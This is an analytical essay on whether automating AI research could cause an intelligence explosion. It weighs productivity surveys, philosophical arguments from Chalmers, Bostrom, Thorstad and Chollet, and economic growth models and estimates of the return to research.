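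Surveys give larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much more value they produced with AI than they would have without it. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. When asked about speed instead, they said three times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

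These estimates may be unreliable because respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial got this badly wrong even about tasks they had just finished. METR's survey respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in that trial were working more slowly with AI. The groups differ, so both results could be true, but only the trial's result is a measurement. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure for its staff was somewhat below four.

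AI also changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive chart of her results in an hour, which would have taken her two days by hand. She is about 16 times as fast on that task, but without AI she wouldn't have built the chart at all, because it wasn't worth two days. The agent has therefore saved her much less than two days of useful work. METR suspects that people's answers about how much AI speeds them up include many tasks like this, and that some of Anthropic's employees count them too.

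Counting code has the same problem, and it leaves out the other parts of research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it eight times as fast, she finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast, provided the rest of the job takes as long as before. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's output. The size of the gain depends on how far extra code can substitute for the other work.

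## Whether greater intelligence makes a better designer of intelligence

If AI agents took over all the research at an AI company, each model would build the next. This would lead to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted only if each model were also a better designer than its predecessor, by enough to keep the series going. Good thought this was obviously true. Philosophers have since tried to explain why it should be, and their critics doubt that it is.

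### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, provided that nothing such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest gets in the way.

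Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle copy. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method until it yields geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, since a more accurate simulation is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

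The third premise rests on Good's chain of designers, in which each machine builds a better one than its own maker could. This works only if the gains do not dwindle from one machine to the next. Chalmers therefore assumes a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He is less worried that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it.

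"10% more intelligent" only makes sense on a particular scale, and Chalmers concedes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale they score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the growth no longer looks explosive. The choice of scale partly determines whether gains are proportional, but it doesn't affect whether the series ever produces a machine that can, for example, cure a given disease.

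Chalmers also restates the argument without using the word "intelligence". It needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises with G. If people with a programming ability of 100 can build a system with an ability of 110, that system must be able to build one with at least 121. This version is easier to test, since programming is easier to measure than intelligence. But it can also fail if G explodes while H hardly changes.

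### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. As a machine becomes more intelligent, it can put more effort into improving itself, so optimisation power rises. How fast it improves then depends on whether recalcitrance rises too.

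In one of Bostrom's models, a machine that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the results: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. One can reproduce these figures by assuming that the human designers' effort stays constant, and that the machine contributes as much as they do at first and then more in proportion to its intelligence. Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance gives very different results:

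| As intelligence doubles, further improvement becomes | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Half as hard | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| No harder or easier | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Twice as hard | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

All three series start at the same speed, and their first doublings are only months apart. A year of fast progress would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

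Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall because he supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Each doubling is a bigger improvement than the last, so if it takes no more effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since the research needed to sustain Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

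Bostrom also expected easy gains from more data and better hardware. Both have since brought large improvements, but at a rapidly rising cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Because investment has grown so quickly, fast progress doesn't show that the systems are becoming easier to improve.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

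Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality beyond an example. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing's computer also could not design anything itself. And Turing may have been no more intelligent than many contemporaries who designed nothing, so the example doesn't show that intelligence made the difference.

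Thorstad adds general reasons to expect a slowdown, including physical limits and the fact that good ideas tend to become harder to find. He also cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The results for chess and go are weaker evidence than they look, because players' ratings are defined on a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steadily rising rating therefore means exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad's conclusion thus depends on the choice of scale as much as Chalmers's does. This doesn't establish proportionality, because neither ratings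 nor odds measure the ability to design anything.

Thorstad says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments support only the weaker claim that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it. He seems to be right about that. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, all but two of whom were comfortable discussing an explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

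Some researchers have since tried to supply the missing evidence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster.

Other models don't need the proportionality thesis. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, total research effort doubles even though no researcher is cleverer. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that growth in intelligence itself still needs a model. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is entirely correct.

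### Chollet on setting and science

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence depends on its setting. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to build on, and even today people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) agrees with him that the people who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone.

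He applied the same reasoning to design. No individual human can build a human-level AI, and if people ever build one, it will have taken billions of brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A machine somewhat more intelligent than one person would still be much less capable than the civilisation that built it, so Chalmers was wrong, in his first step, to compare the machine with a single human designer.

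Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that humans differ too little from one another to show what a very different mind could do. Nobody could have inferred that humans would never reach the Moon from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and surpassed all accumulated human understanding of go in three days.

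Go is a special case because a program can check perfectly who has won. But Chollet's objection applies best to an isolated machine. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model that has learned from much of the world's writing and can use the same tools as its human staff. Those copies would have most of what Chollet thinks a lone machine would lack.

Chollet also used the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. From this he concluded that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign". Most of the problems it covers have no pattern to learn. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row will probably land heads again, and a method that can learn this has an advantage.

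His case from the history of science is stronger. His earlier essay *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argued that science already improves itself, since every discovery provides tools for the next, but advances only linearly despite exponentially growing resources. To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and took the best discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

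Chollet then modelled an AI that uses each discovery to speed up the next, while the value of each discovery shrinks by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge levels off, so its speed levels off too, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. But the simulation gives little support to the constant factor. With a constant factor, the drop from 801 to 310 would imply about 120 for the third researcher, but the simulation gave 246. He also accepts that progress could look exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained. So we can't tell from the model whether the AI would stall before or after it passed its designers.

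In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky partly agreed about recent science but blamed human institutions and the need for every new person to learn everything from scratch. He added that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems progress linearly. The graph does refute it, but it shows growth of a few per cent a year, which isn't an explosion.

Population growth is a better historical comparison. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. In Kremer's equations, population and productivity raise each other, so growth accelerates. AI could bring back this kind of link, because AI research can produce more AI researchers. But population growth didn't keep accelerating. Thorstad recounts that a famous model from 1960 extrapolated the trend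 to an infinite population by 2026.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where progress comes from

A machine that became a better designer might still not get far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long exchange, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across an economy, so no single system could improve itself far beyond the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let one system do so.

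The record of AI so far mostly supports Hanson's view that most innovations are small. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms improve largely through many small changes that add up, and less through breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Ideas also spread, as when NanoGPT contestants borrowed techniques from elsewhere.

But an agent that could find a hundred small improvements a week would speed up its company's research without any deep insight, and the company could keep the improvements secret. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

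In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue in his case for one system as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself again. One of his arguments is that human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that extra brain became more valuable as the mind's "software" improved. This is evidence that more intelligence helped our ancestors survive, but it is much weaker evidence about design, because those brains evolved by natural selection and their owners had no part in designing them.

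He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He takes this to show how badly human minds combine. A research community divides its work much better than a crowd choosing one chess move, so it would probably be harder for a single mind to beat.

### Chess engines and coding agents

Stockfish plays chess far better than any of its programmers, but it can't write code. An enormous gain in one intellectual ability has brought no gain in the ability to design a successor. Supporters of the proportionality thesis can correctly reply that chess isn't general intelligence, but then superhuman performance at a task can count as evidence for the thesis only if the task requires abilities that a designer uses.

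Chollet similarly distinguishes skill from intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. By this standard, Stockfish is highly skilled at chess but not intelligent.

AlphaZero's self-play comes closer to Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity, because each gain in play helped produce the next. But self-play gave AlphaZero no ability useful outside its games.

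Coding agents are a fairer test, because programming is part of designing AI. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that were better at programming also seem to have been better at making improvements. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. Programming skill apparently helps with design, but design ability doesn't rise in fixed proportion to it.

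### Narrow and broad capability

An AI might keep getting better at improving AI code without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" capability, which helps find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise narrow capability, which leads to still better algorithms. Broad capability plays no part in this loop, so it could improve slowly even as the loop accelerated. In Chalmers's terms, G could explode without H doing so.

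This could happen because an AI can test a cheaper training method much faster than a business strategy or a new medical treatment. It may also lack the data to learn about strategies and treatments. The agents that did well on research tasks with a score, and badly on those without one, fit this pattern.

Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp division a strong simplification. Fast progress could extend to mathematics and programming in general, where answers are also easy to check, and could eventually spread to other work. For instance, an AI that excelled at finding learning algorithms might find one that needed far less data to learn medicine. Better algorithms would then make up for the lack of data that had limited broad capability.

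Even the narrow loop may run only for a while. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises the overall gain to 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that process can bring it to 2. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

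## When improvements compound and when they fade

Each improvement to AI makes it a better or cheaper researcher for finding the next one, but also leaves one fewer discovery to make. Progress compounds if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. Economists already had equations for comparing these effects in whole economies, and in the past few years they have begun to estimate the values for AI.

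### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI technology and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. The usual model, which Ord takes as his starting point, is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the overall speed and r determines how strongly progress depends on the level already reached. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is ½, A eventually grows with the square of time. For any r below 1, growth falls short of exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. Above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. (Some other equations give growth that outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity.)

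Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, that factor is about 0.71, so the second doubling takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and infinitely many doublings fit into about three years and five months. If r is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.41, so the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes two years.

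Lovelock's big steps were to arrive in years, then months, then seconds, which requires an r above 1. Moore's law, with its constant doubling time, has an r of exactly 1.

### Jones's research equation

The growth equation doesn't explain where r comes from. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that does, although he designed it for whole economies:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers working at the same time who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^λ times as fast, or about 1.4 times if λ is 0.5. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed staff, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, a team that now improves its product by 10% a year will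 improve it by 5% a year once the product is twice as good.

With a fixed human staff, growth therefore fades. For A to grow at a steady rate, L has to grow too, and A's growth rate then settles at λ/β times L's. Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the return to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then the number of copies the company can run, which depends on its compute, C, and on how efficiently its models use it. If A measures that efficiency, then L = CA, and doubling A doubles the staff. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

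dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Better AI adds λ to the exponent by supplying more researchers, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is when the return to research exceeds 1.

Compute affects the speed of progress but not r. If a company doubles its chips once, it makes progress 2^λ times as fast, but progress that was going to fade still will. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which more compute or staff can produce rapid progress that isn't self-sustaining, and a self-sustaining loop may at first be too slow to notice.

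### A case on each side of 1

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts λ at about 0.39 and β at about 0.48 for the chess program Stockfish. If AI research had the same exponents, r would be 0.92, and each doubling would take 6% longer than the last. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.1, and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. The table compares these cases with an exponential and with two more extreme values, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

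| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | A reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 years | 37 years | Never |
| 0.92 | 10 months | 6.6 years | Never |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. With an r of 0.92, progress is fading but still reaches that gain in under seven years. With an r of 1.1, progress is heading for infinity but reaches the same gain less than three years sooner. Whether improvements compound or fade matters a great deal in the long run, but when r is near the dividing line, which side it falls on is a poor guide to the next few years.

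### Estimates of the return to research

If output and research effort have both grown steadily, dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of the return to research. This doesn't require knowing λ and β separately.

Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors published the best-known estimates for ordinary industries in 2020. From 1948 to 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives a return of 0.27. Their more careful figure is 0.32. If λ is 1, that implies a β of about 3.1, so keeping growth steady takes between eight and nine times as many researchers each time productivity doubles. In computing hardware, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much less steeply with productivity than it did elsewhere.

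Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the same national data and got a return of about 0.25, but they doubt that the data support the equation. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 yearly observations give about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The data don't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that hiring researchers had no effect. Few people would believe that, but since the data can't exclude it, the case for the equation has to rest on something other than these data. The count of researchers is also rough, since Bloom and his co-authors obtained it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates.

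The Stockfish data are better. They cover 2013 to 2024 and show a clear effect of research effort on progress, with a return of 0.83. But Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day, so the estimate reflects the value of experiments at least as much as the value of programmers. Such progress can also be uneven, as it was in 2020, when Stockfish made a large jump after its developers added a neural network.

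Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects evidence on gains in AI efficiency. The compute needed for a given result in image recognition had halved about every 15 months. For training language models, it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The cost of running a language model had halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months. They also cite a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half the types covered had hardly improved in several decades.

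Whether improvements compound or fade can depend on which of these figures is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that research staff at the leading AI companies have grown 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. With that growth, a halving time of 15 months gives a return of 0.6, eight months gives 1.2, six months gives 1.6 and 3.6 months gives 2.7.

Tadepalli also compares published estimates for software, including work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

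| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | None given | 1–4 |

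The estimates for AI mostly centre above 1, and all of them are far above the return for the American economy. This is evidence that AI software is unusually promising for a feedback loop. But most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates may also share an upward bias, because those that count only staff leave out the compute used for experiments. That compute has grown faster than the staff, so including it would lower the return.

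### Why cheaper copies may not be enough

The step from human to AI labour relied on the assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because by the same logic enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, and capability is the share of all tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Progress accelerates by itself only if the return exceeds 1 for both efficiency and capability.

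Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

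The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the model and on historical data that may no longer apply, so it is not a 49% chance of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

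The figure for capability may be too favourable, because Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But deciding whether to give up on an idea may take a researcher only an hour, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were worse at such decisions than at coding work that takes days.

### The calibration of September 2026

The substitution in Jones's equation describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the present loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain itself. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input:

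(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

If the product exceeds 1, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

Algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly threefold a year. One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, based on the assumption that research inputs have grown equally fast.

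For the last elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They define capability as e raised to the power of this score. Across released models, they find an elasticity of capability to training compute of about 6.5, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points to the score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, since it lets a company get twice as much out of the same compute.

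There is almost no direct evidence for the middle elasticity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the product passes 1 if one more point on the index raises research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether that is realistic, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Suppose that AI now raises their output fourfold, the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll. The gain per point is then

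ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%, and the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

Suppose that outside inputs double algorithmic efficiency. The new models score 4.5 points more, which raises research effort by about 48%. With a return of 1, this eventually raises efficiency by another 48%. The next round adds about 25%, and the gains keep shrinking. If the elasticities stayed constant, efficiency would eventually rise almost fivefold, compared with the doubling from outside inputs alone. The loop would then account for more than half of all progress, even though it falls well short of sustaining itself.

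### How far the result could move

The result depends heavily on the uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's output:

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 |
| Eightfold | 13% | 0.84 |
| Twelvefold | 16% | 1.01 |

A twelvefold uplift would just reach the threshold. But as newer models score higher, the same uplift is spread over more points. A model 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore need an uplift of about 22-fold.

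Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and METR's Thomas Kwa said only that the uplift from coding agents was more than twofold. Research also depends on experiments, so an uplift in people's productivity raises total research effort by less. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people's work contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.19.

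Correcting other errors could raise the product. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If uplift had doubled from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent gain would be 17% per point and the product about 1.1. Nobody has published measurements that would settle this.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. If the true figure is tenfold and research inputs have still grown threefold, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and the product is 1.2 even with a fourfold uplift. But companies now devote much more compute to coding agents than they did when researchers made most of these estimates. If research inputs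 are growing faster than threefold, the return is lower.

The 6.5 figure may not apply to algorithms either, because it comes from comparing models with different amounts of compute. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, better algorithms might add fewer points once compute stops growing.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. That conclusion is reasonable given the numbers they chose, but the figures they cite also allow a product of 0.2 or 1.2. The calculation therefore shows what needs measuring better than it shows which side of the threshold AI is on.

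### Limits that a constant return leaves out

All these calculations treat the exponents as constants, but there are reasons to expect them to change. With a constant λ, any increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress by a predictable factor. If λ is 0.5 and a company goes from a thousand AI researchers to a billion, Jones's equation predicts progress a thousand times as fast, so a year's work would take under nine hours.

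Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that there must be a limit on how fast research can progress, however many researchers there are. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they can build on it. Better tools for dividing up and combining work raise the limit, and AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results at once. But AIs also tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

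The outcome depends on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, a return above 1 still leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not make it keep rising. In Trammell's model too, a return below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone, so the limit on parallel work can only weaken the case for such an explosion.

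Ideas may also become harder to find at an increasing rate as a research approach nears its limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this with a frontier at X = 1. At level x, the difficulty of further progress rises at the rate 2/(1 − x), which is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at x = 0.8. The loop sustains itself while the boost AI gives to research exceeds this rate. With a constant boost of 5, improvements compound until x reaches 0.6 and then fade, so in this model a period of real compounding doesn't imply that it will continue. A new approach to AI could move the frontier outwards and start the process again.

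### Loops through revenue, chips and data

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of compute, but AI companies keep buying more. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Companies can use those chips to train better models, run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Revenue can also pay for training data, and wider use of AI generates more of it.

Several feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement for itself and 0.4 for its rival, which copies its methods. Progress in either laboratory would fade without the other. With both, one unit of improvement in each leads to 1.1 units in each, then 1.21, and so on. Software, chips and revenue can support one another in the same way.

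One of these loops doesn't require AI to do research. If AI raises output enough to pay for the chips that train better AI, capability can accelerate while people still make all the discoveries. This already happens in part within individual companies, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors fund most of the companies' expansion. The loop therefore currently depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it has earned.

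*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation to an economy with several kinds of research. Better software helps hardware researchers, better hardware helps software researchers, and both raise the output that pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work, expresses this condition in terms of money. Every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

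In a model that uses historical estimates of the returns to research, growth explodes once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate only doubles, so most of the effect appears near the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen more slowly for chips than in other fields. In a simple simulation, AI that did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite output within six years.

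These thresholds are low because the basic model assumes that doubling the output of the automated tasks always raises total output by the same percentage, however far the other tasks lag behind. If AI did 13% of tasks and became a million times as productive at them, total output would rise sixfold. If the economy instead needed its tasks in fixed proportions, output would rise by at most about 15%, as people moved to the remaining tasks. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks from lagging tasks are important, and show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

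Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These are the writers' judgements, informed by the same kind of model. The ordering makes sense because a second chip factory is as useful as the first, while a second copy of an idea adds nothing. But factories take much longer to build than software, and Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

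## How fast the cycle of improvement can turn

Lovelock expected cyborgs to be fast mainly because of their wiring. An electrical signal travels along a copper wire at about 200,000 kilometres a second, while the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Wire is therefore roughly two million times as fast, which is presumably why Lovelock wrote, in an extract reproduced by Peter Fisk, that electronic life could in theory think a million times faster than people. He thought this improbable in practice and settled on 10,000, without giving a calculation. He also put humans at about 10,000 times the speed of plants, and he seems to have liked the parallel. He told BBC Science Focus that the signals themselves differ by a factor of 10,000, which is far too low.

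Lovelock's examples don't all use the same factor for how much longer time would feel to a cyborg. He wrote that a flight to Australia would be 10,000 times more boring for a cyborg and would feel like about 3,000 years. But at 10,000 times as long, a day's flight would feel like 27 years, and 3,000 years would require a factor of about a million. His example of a newborn cyborg fits the factor of 10,000 better. In the Nautilus passage, it "comes alive" in about an hour, which would feel like 14 months, close to the age of Lovelock's own first memory.

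Fast signals also don't guarantee fast thought, because a language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes. Even a very fast thinker has to deal with a world that runs at its usual speed. Lovelock accepted this for travel, writing that cyborgs would face the same physical restraints as people and could move no faster. He didn't apply the point to self-improvement, which also involves waiting for physical processes.

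### Fast thought and slow experiments

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 90 of them thinking, writing code and studying results, and ten waiting for experiments to run. A machine that works 10,000 times as fast does the 90 days' work in 13 minutes, but the project still takes ten days. If a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

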